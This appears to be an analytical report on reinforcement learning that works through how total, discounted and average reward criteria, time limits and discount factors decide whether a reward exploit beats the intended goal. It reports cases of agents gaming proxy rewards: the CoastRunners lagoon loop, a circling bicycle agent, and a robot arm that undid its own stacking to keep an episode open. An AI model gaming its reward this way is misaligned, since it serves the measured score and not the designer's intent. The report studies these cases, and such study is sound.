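# How reward rate, cumulative return and discounting decide whether an exploit beats the goal

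## The question, the terms and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and the designer decides what earns it. Designers can rarely express what they want as a formula, so they tend to reward something easier to measure, such as the score in a game. Sometimes the agent finds an exploit, which is behaviour that earns reward without achieving what the designer intended. Often the exploit is to collect a small reward again and again, while the intended task is long and the agent may fail at it. Which option is better for the agent depends partly on the rule that combines its rewards over time into a single number.

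The best-known case comes from a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play it. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

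The post does not include how far ahead the training counted rewards, whether it gave later rewards less weight, or how long each game lasted. A boat that circles for ten minutes collects about twice as much as one that circles for five, so the score is hard to interpret without the time it took. We cannot tell from the 20 percent figure which rule for adding up rewards favoured the lagoon, or whether training used the same rule as OpenAI's reported result.

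OpenAI's starter agent for Universe, the software platform named in the post, dates from the same period, and its code is still public. One file, *a3c.py*, reduces a reward's weight by one percent for each step of delay and cuts off each game at a step limit. When a game ends, the program prints the sum of the rewards without this reduction, so a researcher watching the screen would have seen a different quantity from the one that training increased. Nothing links this code to the CoastRunners run, though, and that run may have used different settings.

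Other games have produced similar loops. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2021 competition for agents that play NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Success is so rare that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing, so developers commonly train on the game's score. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. In a set of battles based on StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of killing the units, because a dead enemy yields no more reward.

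Dharna and colleagues conclude from the boat example that a reward function can't be judged apart from its environment, because a trail of rewards along a path is harmless until the rewards respawn. They are right, but even when both are specified, whether the exploit beats the goal can depend on how we score rewards that arrive at different times.

### States, policies and three ways of keeping score

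The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the boat is, how fast it is moving and which targets are standing. An action is something the agent can do in that state. For each state and action, the model gives the expected reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities.

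An agent that follows a policy receives a stream of rewards, one per step. Comparing policies requires reducing each stream to a single number, and the rule for doing so is called the optimality criterion. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) defines an optimal policy as one whose value, measured by the chosen criterion, is at least as high as that of any other policy. In the formulas below, $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ is the reward on step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expected value, which is the probability-weighted average when the agent follows $\pi$.

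Total reward, or cumulative return, is the plain sum up to a last step $T$, which may be the end of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) or a fixed limit:

$$V_{\text{total}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\right]$$

Discounted reward multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, for each step of delay. A $\gamma$ closer to 1 gives the agent a longer effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still matter to it:

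$$V_{\gamma}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}R_t\right]$$

Average reward, also known as the reward rate or gain, is the long-run reward per step:

$$g(\pi)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1+R_2+\dots+R_T\right]}{T}$$

The second and third formulas both arose because the plain sum may be infinite in a task that never ends, and two infinite sums give no basis for choosing between policies. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Ronald Howard turned to the average for this reason in 1960, and in 1962 David Blackwell took up the discounted sum that Richard Bellman had studied a few years earlier. Discounting has since become the most popular criterion in reinforcement learning.

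In this report, "exploit dominance" means that the exploit scores higher than pursuing the goal under a given criterion. The phrase is not an established technical term, and it is unrelated to dominance in game theory, where one strategy does at least as well as another whatever the other players do. An exploit may dominate under one criterion and lose under another, so the phrase is incomplete without a named criterion.

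There is an established definition close by. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the two rewards rank in opposite order:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

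In this definition, $J$ is an expected discounted sum, with $\gamma$ given as part of the environment. The definition therefore describes what goes wrong between two reward functions under a fixed criterion, while exploit dominance describes what happens when the criterion changes and the reward function stays the same.

### The worked example

Suppose an agent at a starting point can either use an exploit or attempt the goal its designer wants it to reach. The exploit is a loop that takes one step, gives 1 point and returns the agent to the starting point. The attempt takes 20 steps and earns nothing before the last step, which gives 200 points with probability one half and otherwise nothing, for an average of 100 points. The agent chooses only at the starting point, so once it sets out for the goal, it continues for all 20 steps.

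In the "ending" version, the attempt ends the task, whether or not it succeeds. In decision-process terms, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and which gives no reward. In the "restarting" version, the agent returns immediately to the starting point and can choose again. Looping never ends the task in either version, although a time limit might.

| Policy | Steps 1 to 19 | Step 20 | From step 21 on |
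|---|---|---|---|
| Always loop | 1 per step | 1 | 1 per step |
| Attempt the goal, ending version | 0 | 100 on average | 0 |
| Always attempt the goal, restarting version | 0 | 100 on average | the same 20 steps, over and over |

The numbers are invented, and small enough that every result can be checked by hand. In the discounted formula, the first reward has full weight, so the reward for reaching the goal, which arrives on step 20, has weight $\gamma^{19}$, not $\gamma^{20}$. The 100 points can replace the coin toss because all the formulas use expected values.

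CoastRunners could fit either version, because OpenAI does not say in its post whether the game stopped or a new race began when the boat crossed the finishing line. The boat would have stopped earning points if the game ended there, but it could have kept earning them by racing if a new race began at once.

### What is optimal and what an agent learns

The decision process and the criterion determine which policy is optimal, so anyone who knows the probabilities and rewards can calculate it without training an agent. A learning algorithm may find a different policy, because it starts without that information and has to learn from the actions it tries. In the worked example, one agent in eight will fail in its first three attempts at the goal and go sixty steps without a point, while the loop earns points every time. Such an agent could easily give up on the goal even under a criterion that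 favours it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of the boat race, set on a ring of eight cells. The boat loses 1 point with each step and earns 3 when it enters an arrow tile clockwise. Every second cell is an arrow tile, so a boat that sails round the ring alternately gains 2 points and loses 1. A boat that exploits the reward by stepping on and off the first arrow tile gets exactly the same sequence, and both collect 50 points over a 100-step episode. Every criterion therefore scores the two routes equally, so whichever one an agent settles on must depend on how it learns. In practice, agents tend to settle on the exploit. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on the arrow reward alone discovers the back-and-forth by itself.

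Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same boat race to language models as a text grid. The models had no training on the task, and the prompt left out both the aim and the rewards. GPT-5-mini fell into an exploit, a two-cell loop on one arrow tile, and averaged only 9.43 points per episode. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps, as the designer wanted, and averaged 24.07. This was close to the maximum visible reward, since a boat could earn at most 25 points in a 50-step episode. A perfectly executed loop would also have earned 25, but in the plotted episode GPT-5-mini settled into its loop only after step 36, too late to earn most of those points.

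Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward of these gridworlds, and the models got stuck on strategies that gave reward early, before they had found the safe policy. They attribute this to a failure of exploration. If that is right, changing the criterion alone would not have helped, because training cannot favor a policy the agent has never tried.

Skalse and colleagues note that not all known cases of reward hacking are optimal even under the proxy, since learning algorithms often settle on suboptimal policies. They add that better optimisation can change behaviour suddenly. One agent in a simulated running task started cartwheeling and did so much better than its predecessors that it broke the simulator. The lagoon policy in CoastRunners may not have been optimal either. It scored higher than the average human player and, by OpenAI's account, higher than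 a boat could by completing the course normally, but neither comparison shows that it was the highest-scoring policy.

An exploit's higher score also doesn't show what the agent is trying to achieve. Alex Turner, a researcher who writes on the site turntrout, distinguishes between finding an unintended solution that happens to earn more reward and seeking reward for its own sake. Turner argues that almost all the cases observed so far are of the first kind. Exploit dominance is a comparison of scores, so it doesn't depend on the agent's motives.

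The learner may also use a different criterion from the one that defines the task. Leike and colleagues use no discounting in their gridworlds, but their agents discount at 0.99 per step. They call this an "optimization trick" and use it to keep the agents' estimates of future reward from diverging. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discount factors that belong to the environment, as when money loses value over time, from artificial ones that are part of the solution method.

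In practice, it is hard to separate discounting as part of the objective from discounting as a training setting. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably with a discount factor below 1, even when the objective has no discounting. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* used 0.9 instead of the usual 0.99 for its well-behaved boats, which were trained on true progress round the track, and reports that the agent failed to learn the lap under heavier discounting. That failure would be a result of training, since the value of a lap to the designer had not changed.

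## Total reward, time limits and tasks that end

Under total reward, a point counts the same whenever it arrives. The value of the loop in the worked example then depends only on how long the agent can keep it up, so a time limit matters a great deal. Suppose the agent has $H$ steps in the ending version, where attempting the goal ends the task.

An agent that heads straight for the goal earns 100 points on average and nothing afterwards. An agent that loops until the time limit of $H$ steps earns $H$ points, so looping earns more when $H$ is above 100. Heading straight for the goal earns more on average when the limit is between 20 and 100 steps. Below 20 steps, the agent doesn't have time to finish an attempt at the goal.

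But the agent has a better option than either whenever $H$ is above 20. It can loop until 20 steps remain and only then set out, which earns 1 point on each of the first $H-20$ steps and 100 on average at the end:

$$(H-20)+100=H+80$$

| Limit $H$ | Go at once | Loop throughout | Loop, then go with 20 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 130 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 180 |
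| 200 | 100 | 200 | 280 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,080 |

Working backwards from the limit confirms that no policy does better. Let $V(n)$ be the highest expected total for an agent at the starting point with $n$ steps left. With fewer than 20 steps only the loop pays, so $V(n)=n$. With exactly 20, setting out earns 100 and looping earns 20, so $V(20)=100$. With more than 20, the agent can set out now for 100 points or take 1 point and face the same choice a step later:

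$$V(n)=\max\{100,\;1+V(n-1)\}=n+80$$

With 21 steps left, for example, an agent earns 100 by setting out for the goal immediately and 101 by looping once first. Looping first also earns more at every earlier step.

A bigger prize doesn't make the agent leave sooner. Leaving at the last moment gives up 20 points from the loop, so it is worthwhile as long as the prize averages more than 20. If the designer raised the average from 100 to 10,000, the agent would still loop until 20 steps remained. The higher prize would only raise the time limit at which going at once and looping throughout earn the same total, from 100 steps to 10,000.

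The agent still succeeds half the time, so the delay doesn't matter to a designer who cares only about success. But a designer who wants a quick result has to wait through 980 steps of looping if the limit is 1,000 steps.

Delaying the attempt increases total reward only because the attempt ends the task. In the restarting version, a limit of 100 steps allows five attempts, worth 500 points on average, so the agent has no reason to loop.

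### Positive circuits

If the ending version has no time limit, an agent that loops $k$ times and then sets out for the goal earns $k+100$ on average, so leaving one step later is always better. Looping forever earns an infinite total, which no fixed departure time can match, so the agent never attempts the goal.

Knox and Stone (2014) make the general argument in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, which studies agents that learn from a person who watches them and presses one key to reward and another to punish. People seem generous in this role. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, including some whose agents performed very badly.

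In many tasks, an agent can return to the state where it began, for example by walking in a circle, and repeat the same actions. A generous trainer can easily make the rewards along such a loop sum to more than zero, creating what Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. Without discounting, repeating the circuit forever earns infinite total reward. An optimal agent therefore avoids a goal that ends the task, because reaching it stops all further reward and leaves a finite total, "regardless of how large the reward is for reaching the goal".

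Without a time limit, a circuit that gives only a small reward per lap can still beat the goal. If a lap earns a hundredth of a point and the goal earns a million, the agent matches the goal after a hundred million laps. But the agent must be able to repeat the lap reliably, because a circuit that might break down or end the task at any moment may have a finite total reward.

Knox and Stone's remedy is to make the task continuing by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reaches the goal, as in the restarting version of the worked example. Their experiments give this some support. The remedy doesn't work with the plain sum, because looping forever and attempting the goal forever then both have infinite totals, so it needs another criterion, such as discounting.

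The problem predates learning from human trainers. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. "Shaping" means giving extra reward for progress so that the agent learns faster. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent in the first experiments earned reward whenever it headed for the goal and received no penalty when it headed away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward while it approached the goal and losing none on the way back.

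Later accounts sometimes change where the bicycle circled. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes it as circling the goal, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled its starting point. The reward works the same way in both versions, but in the original the agent was not staying close to the goal.

Klassen's slides also include a small numerical version without discounting. The agent moves along a short line, losing 1 point for each step and earning 100 for reaching the goal at the right end. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right. Each step to the right then earns a net 2 points and each step to the left still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it steps right and back. Going straight to the goal earns slightly more than 100 points, and stepping back and forth earns more than that after a little over 200 steps.

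Before the designer added the bonus, the agent lost 2 points by stepping right and back, so finishing was the better choice. The bonus turned that round trip into a positive circuit. If the designer had also subtracted 3 points for each step left, as potential-based shaping does, the bonus would have cancelled out over each round trip.

### When total reward favours finishing

A well-developed theory covers when an agent that maximises an undiscounted total will finish its task. It usually uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent has to reach a destination at the lowest expected total cost, and its moves may have random results. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) allows costs to be negative as well as positive, so its results also cover tasks that give rewards along the way.

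A policy is "proper" if, from every state, it is certain to reach the destination eventually, and "improper" if it is not. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that every improper policy has an infinite cost from at least one starting state. If there is also at least one proper policy, then an optimal policy exists and is proper, as *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) sets out in a review of the theory. In terms of reward, the condition is that for every improper policy $\pi$ there is some starting state $s$ with

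$$V_{\text{total}}(\pi,s)=-\infty$$

In a problem with finitely many states, a proper policy has a finite total reward from every state. An optimal policy must do at least as well as any other from every state, so an improper policy with unbounded losses from some state cannot be optimal.

If rewards are never negative, the condition fails whenever the agent can avoid ending the task, because the total reward of a policy that never finishes can't fall below zero. Rewards are never negative in the worked example, or in games where the score can only go up. If a designer uses such a score as the reward, with no time limit and no discounting, the agent has no reason to finish.

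The simplest way to meet the condition is to give every step a cost of at least some fixed positive amount, as *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) usually assumes. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) give the agent a special action at the goal that stops costs from accumulating. All other actions have positive costs, so looping forever has an infinite total cost, while reaching the goal has a finite one. They recommend basing costs on physical quantities, such as time or energy, instead of tuning them until the agent behaves as intended.

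Suppose the designer of the worked example subtracted 2 points per step. Each pass through the loop would then lose 1 point. The attempt would lose 40 points to the penalty and earn 100 on average, for a net 60. An agent that looped $k$ times first would get $60-k$, so it should leave at once. A penalty of half a point wouldn't be enough, because the loop would still earn half a point per step and its total would grow without bound.

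When a loop costs nothing, repeating it forever can have a lower total cost than reaching the goal. *Stochastic shortest path problems*, an online chapter from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, gives an example with two points, each joined to the destination by a path that costs 1. If moving between the two points has a cost, an agent that goes back and forth forever has an infinite total cost. If moving between them costs nothing, the agent's total cost is zero, which is less than the cost of finishing. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) shows that when some cycles have zero or negative cost, an improper policy may be optimal and the standard methods for calculating the best policy may not reach the right answer.

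*The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2017) uses a weaker pair of conditions: the destination is reachable, and no cycle has a negative cost (in reward terms, there are no positive circuits). These conditions keep the lowest cost finite, but they allow zero-cost cycles, so they don't guarantee that an agent left to itself will finish. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) explains that when costs are never negative, adding a small cost to every step solves this problem.

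The theory guarantees only that the agent reaches the end state. In the worked example, a failed attempt also leads to that state, so a penalty for each step makes the agent set out at once without making it more likely to succeed.

A designer can also make finishing attractive by letting the rewards continue afterwards. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) does this with episodes of fixed length. Once the robot reaches the final zone, it earns more per step for standing there than it could while driving. Arriving sooner leaves more steps at this higher reward, so the robot learns to finish early although no part of the reward measures its finishing time. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, which weakens this incentive far from the finish, so the robot also earns reward for maintaining forward speed.

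### Agents that can and cannot see the clock

An agent can loop until 20 steps remain only if it knows how many steps remain. If it can't see the clock, every visit to the starting point looks the same. An agent that always takes the same action there must either head for the goal at once or loop throughout, so it can earn at most the larger of 100 and $H$, and it should choose the loop when the limit exceeds 100 steps. An agent that can see the clock attempts the goal under any limit of at least 20 steps, but starts toward it only when 20 steps remain.

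Choosing at random helps a little. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that can't see the clock does best if it sets out with a probability of about 2 percent at each visit. It then averages about 123 points, compared with 100 for either fixed choice and 180 for an agent that can see the clock.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that when a time limit is part of the task, the remaining time is part of the state and the agent should receive it as an input. Otherwise, the agent can't distinguish between situations with very different prospects. The paper's simplest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for 1 point. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 point for each further step there. In a ten-step episode, the best policy is to stay for nine steps and then jump, for a total of 1.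 An agent that doesn't know the remaining time does best by never jumping.

Hiding the clock sometimes does harm only during training. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move lost the agent 1 point, staying put lost nothing, and an episode lasted at most three steps. An agent with a clock learned to head for the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise to stay put. An agent without a clock set off for the nearest goal even when it was out of reach. The best policy here doesn't need the clock, since every episode allows the same three steps. The agent without one went wrong because it mixed up experiences from different moments in the episode, and so it assigned value to squares from which it could not reach a goal in time.

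Pardo and colleagues found similar effects in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. With episodes of 300 steps, agents that were told how much time remained learned to throw themselves forward just before the end, which the paper calls a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the episode had continued, but a fall after the time limit would not reduce its reward. An agent trained without discounting and without being told the remaining time stood still and collected the bonus.

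Standing still may be a failure of learning rather than an exploit that beats the goal. Without discounting, the same pose can precede a large total reward early in the episode and a small one near the end, and an agent that isn't told how much time is left has to average over the two. Pardo and colleagues report that training became highly unstable under these conditions. Hopping may still have been worth more, with standing still only the safest behavior the agent had managed to learn.

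Leaving the time out of an agent's observations does not reliably prevent last-minute behaviour either. Pardo and colleagues point out that the agent may infer the time from clues such as the distance it has travelled, and that an agent with memory of earlier observations may partly make up for the missing information.

When the limit is only a convenience of training and the real task goes on, they instead advise that the learning algorithm treat the cut-off as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. A Hopper agent trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. However, in the version of the worked example where reaching the goal ends the episode, the same correction would help the exploit. The loop's value would then include estimated reward from after the time limit, but the goal's value would not change because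 reaching it would still end the agent's reward.

### A robot arm that put off finishing

In *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to stack cubes. At every step, the arm lost points according to how far the cubes were from their targets and how far its gripper was from the cubes. It earned one-time bonuses for placing each cube and for completing the stack. Each new episode began with heavy losses because the cubes were back at random positions on the table. This gave the arm an incentive to delay that had nothing to do with collecting small rewards.

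In the training stage that required two cubes, the arm placed the first correctly and then used the second to push it out of place. This kept the episode open, so the arm avoided the penalties at the start of a new one. Anca and colleagues trace this to how they collected data. Each round of training used a fixed number of steps from every simulated arm, so an arm that finished early began its next episode in the same round. They conclude that the arm was maximising its reward over the whole round instead of over the episode.

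This would discourage finishing early, as a penalty on every restart would in the worked example. The training used a discount factor of 0.99, so it is not a pure case of total reward. The explanation also requires rewards from the next episode to count towards decisions in the current one. Elsewhere, Anca and colleagues describe the value of a state as the reward that the arm can gather before the episode ends. If the algorithm worked that way, penalties in the next episode should not have mattered, and the cause of the behaviour is less certain than they suggest.

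Raising the bonuses for placing cubes and completing the stack got the arm to finish. When the bonuses were too high, the arm threw the cubes towards the targets without building a tower.

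## Discounting and the effective horizon

Without a time limit, the loop in the worked example earns an infinite total, and no prize can match it. Discounting makes the loop's value finite. The agent still earns 1 point per step forever, but each point has only $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before, so the whole stream is worth

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

In the ending version, the attempt earns 100 points on average on step 20 and nothing afterwards, which is worth $100\gamma^{19}$. The goal therefore beats the loop when

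$$100\,\gamma^{19}>\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad 100\,\gamma^{19}(1-\gamma)>1$$

The exploit beats the goal unless the discount factor is between about 0.876 and 0.987, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 8 to 78 steps.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Loop forever | Attempt the goal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 5 | 1.4 | Loop |
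| 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 13.5 | Goal |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 37.7 | Goal |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 68.1 | Goal |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 82.6 | Loop |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 98.1 | Loop |

When the discount factor is low, the agent gives little weight to the distant prize. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward on step 20 has about 1.4 percent of its full weight, so the 100 points count as 1.4, less than the 1.8 from the first two passes through the loop.

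The upper edge exists because a patient agent loses very little by waiting, even though it gives the prize nearly its full weight. If the agent loops once before setting out, it gains 1 point but receives the prize a step later, which lowers the prize's value by a fraction $1-\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.95, the delay lowers the prize's value by about 1.9 points, so the agent should leave at once. At 0.99, the reduction is only about 0.8 points, so the agent should loop first. It faces the same choice at every later step and loops again, so it never sets out, although it always values the goal at more than 80 points.

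Under a time limit, the best plan was to loop for a while and leave at the last moment. Discounting gives no reason to do that. Looping $k$ times and then setting out is worth

$$(1-\gamma^k)\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^k\cdot 100\,\gamma^{19}$$

This is a weighted average of the loop's value and the goal's value, so it can't be higher than both. The agent should either leave immediately or stay forever.

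The window exists only if the prize is large enough. The goal does best relative to the loop at a discount factor of 0.95, where the prize must average about 53 points for the goal to win. Under a time limit, a prize above 20 points was enough. A larger prize widens the window but doesn't remove its upper edge, because the loop's value grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With an average prize of 10,000 points, an agent with an effective horizon much above 10,000 steps would still loop forever.

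The upper edge exists because the agent receives no more reward after reaching the goal. In the restarting version, the agent can attempt the goal repeatedly, for a total discounted return of $100\gamma^{19}/(1-\gamma^{20})$. This exceeds the loop's return at every discount factor above about 0.871, so only the lower edge remains.

A window like this can occur in any decision process with enough choices. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a 1966 result by Richard Smallwood that in a finite decision process, the range of discount factors divides into a finite number of intervals, and within each interval a single policy is optimal throughout. The same policy may be optimal in two separate intervals, as looping is here, so it is risky to test an agent's sensitivity to discounting with only a couple of discount factors. A researcher who tried 0.8 and 0.99 in the worked example would find looping optimal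 at both and might conclude that the discount factor made no difference.

### Discounting as a chance of being stopped

Discounting can also describe an agent that values all rewards equally but may be stopped before it collects them. Suppose that after each step the agent has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of being stopped permanently. It reaches the second step with probability $\gamma$, the third with probability $\gamma^2$, and so on, so its expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted sum.

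In the worked example, an agent heading for the goal is still running on step 20 with probability $\gamma^{19}$. An agent that loops completes $1/(1-\gamma)$ passes on average before it stops. At the lower edge of the window, about 8 percent of attempts at the goal last long enough to finish, for an average of 8 points, and a looping agent also gets about 8 passes. At the upper edge, 78 percent last long enough, and the loop runs for 78 passes on average. Between the edges, the goal yields more on average because the agent is likely enough to reach it and the loop doesn't run long enough to match it.

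Dewanto and Gallagher give examples of hazards that might justify this reading, such as a person shutting down a robot, an engine failure caused by the weather, or the death of an animal. The hazard has to be independent of what the agent does and equally likely on every step. If stopping depends on the state or the action, a single discount factor may describe it badly. For example, an operator who switches off robots that go round in circles is a hazard mainly to the loop, but a constant $\gamma$ would apply the same risk to the loop and the goal.

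A time limit doesn't fit the reading of discounting as a constant chance of being stopped either. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent has no chance of being stopped until step 100, when it is certain to be. Going straight for the goal and looping throughout both earn 100 points under that limit. A discount factor of 0.99 also gives the agent 100 steps on average, but the loop is then worth 100 points and the goal only 82.6, because some attempts end before the agent reaches the goal at step 20. The time left under a limit also shrinks with each pass through the loop, whereas an agent with a constant chance of being stopped expects as much time ahead after a thousand passes as after one.

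Discounting can also represent a real preference for earlier rewards. If the rewards are money, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ is the interest rate per step, so a discount factor of 0.99 means about 1 percent interest per step. That could be reasonable for an investment that pays once a year. In a video game where the agent acts 15 times a second, the same discount factor would mean about 1 percent interest every fifteenth of a second or, if $\gamma$ is read as the probability of surviving each step, an average life of less than seven seconds.

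Dewanto and Gallagher point out that trial episodes usually have a fixed length, even when the agent trains on discounted reward. If researchers instead drew the lengths at random, with a $1-\gamma$ chance of stopping at each step, the average total reward would match the discounted value. With fixed lengths, the reported score and the training objective can favor different policies, so an exploit can win in training and lose in evaluation, or the reverse.

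### The printer and the mailroom

*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) gives an example of the lower edge, adapted from a paper by Sridhar Mahadevan. The agent, which we can picture as an office robot, can make a short trip to a printer for 5 points or a longer one to a mailroom for 20. With a discount factor of 0.7, it chooses the printer. The printer isn't an exploit, because the designer wants both errands done, but the robot faces the same kind of choice as the agent in the worked example, between a small reward that comes quickly and a large one that takes longer.

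The lengths of the trips determine where the choice changes. A round trip to the printer takes 5 steps and a round trip to the mailroom takes 10, with the reward on the last step of each. The robot then starts again. Repeating one errand forever is worth

$$\text{printer: }\frac{5\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^5}\qquad\text{mailroom: }\frac{20\gamma^9}{1-\gamma^{10}}$$

Since $1-\gamma^{10}=(1-\gamma^5)(1+\gamma^5)$, the mailroom is worth more than the printer when $4\gamma^5>1+\gamma^5$, which means $\gamma$ is above $3^{-1/5}$, or about 0.803. At $\gamma=0.7$, the printer is worth about 1.44 and the mailroom 0.83, although the mailroom gives 2 points per step and the printer only 1. In a footnote, Schneckenreither corrects Mahadevan's paper, which put the threshold at 0.75.

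Repetition makes the printer harder to beat. If the robot could run only one errand, the printer would be worth $5\gamma^4$ and the mailroom $20\gamma^9$, so it would prefer the mailroom at any discount factor above about 0.758. When it can repeat errands, it has time for two printer trips during each mail trip, and the first gives its reward five steps before the mail does. Any exploit that the agent can repeat quickly has a similar advantage. The range of discount factors at which the robot prefers the mailroom has no upper limit here, because neither errand stops it from earning more reward.

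*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) uses a similar choice between 1 point immediately and 2 points after five steps, where small discount factors favour the immediate point. It describes choosing the action with the highest discounted value as a way to solve a problem, not a definition of the problem. That criticism applies when the designer cares about long-run performance and chose $\gamma$ for convenience. If the robot really had a 30 percent chance of breaking down on every step, the printer would be the right choice.

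### Missing the goal when every step has a cost

Discounting also weakens the guarantee that a per-step penalty provides under total reward. A penalty of 1 per step forever adds up to only $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a heavily penalized route to the goal may lose more than that.

Georgiev and colleagues make the point in general form in their Proposition 3, published in March 2026. It covers tasks where every action has a positive cost until the agent stops at the goal. If the agent can reach the goal at a finite total cost but can also go round a cycle that doesn't include the goal, then for some costs and discount factor, the policy with the lowest discounted cost never reaches the goal, so its undiscounted cost is infinite.

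The proof compares the discounted cost of going round a cycle forever with that of reaching the goal. If one trip round a cycle of $N$ steps has a discounted cost of $\bar c$, going round forever has a total cost of $\bar c/(1-\gamma^N)$. The route to the goal has a finite number of steps, so its discounted cost is also finite. The last step is to choose costs and a discount factor that make the cycle's total lower. The proposition shows that such failures are possible, but whether one occurs in a particular task depends on that task's costs, path lengths and discount factor.

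Their example has six positions in a line, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. The agent starts at 0 and can move one position left or right. Each move costs the number of its current position plus 1, so the walk to the goal costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 15 in total. If the agent tries to move left from position 0, it stays where it is and pays 1. Staying there forever is the cheaper option when

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}<1+2\gamma+3\gamma^2+4\gamma^3+5\gamma^4$$

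Staying forever in the position with the lowest penalty per step is better than walking to the goal when the discount factor is below about 0.916. At 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 10 for staying and about 11.4 for walking, so the optimal policy is to stay. At 0.95, the totals are 20 and about 13.1, so the agent goes to the goal.

A discount factor of 0.916 gives an effective horizon of about 12 steps. The walk to the goal takes only five, but the agent can still miss it because the penalties rise along the way, and much of the benefit of arriving lies beyond the horizon. That benefit is avoiding a penalty of 1 on each later step.

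Georgiev and colleagues accept that discounting may suit highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but they consider it dangerous in robotics, where the discounted cost can differ greatly from the true cost. They mention setting the discount factor as close to 1 as possible in the hope that the agent won't ignore the goal, which works in their example. In the ending version of the worked example, raising $\gamma$ favors the loop over the goal, because the loop earns points and a higher $\gamma$ gives later points more weight. Before raising $\gamma$ to make an agent finish, a designer needs to know whether the alternative to finishing earns or loses reward.

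Combining the two remedies would solve the problem only at the upper edge. Suppose the designer subtracts 2 points per step in the worked example, so that each pass through the loop loses 1 point. The upper edge disappears, and the lower edge falls slightly, from 0.876 to about 0.867. The goal then gives a higher discounted return than the loop at every discount factor above the lower edge, but an agent with an effective horizon of 5 steps would still loop forever.

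### No fixed horizon is long enough for every task

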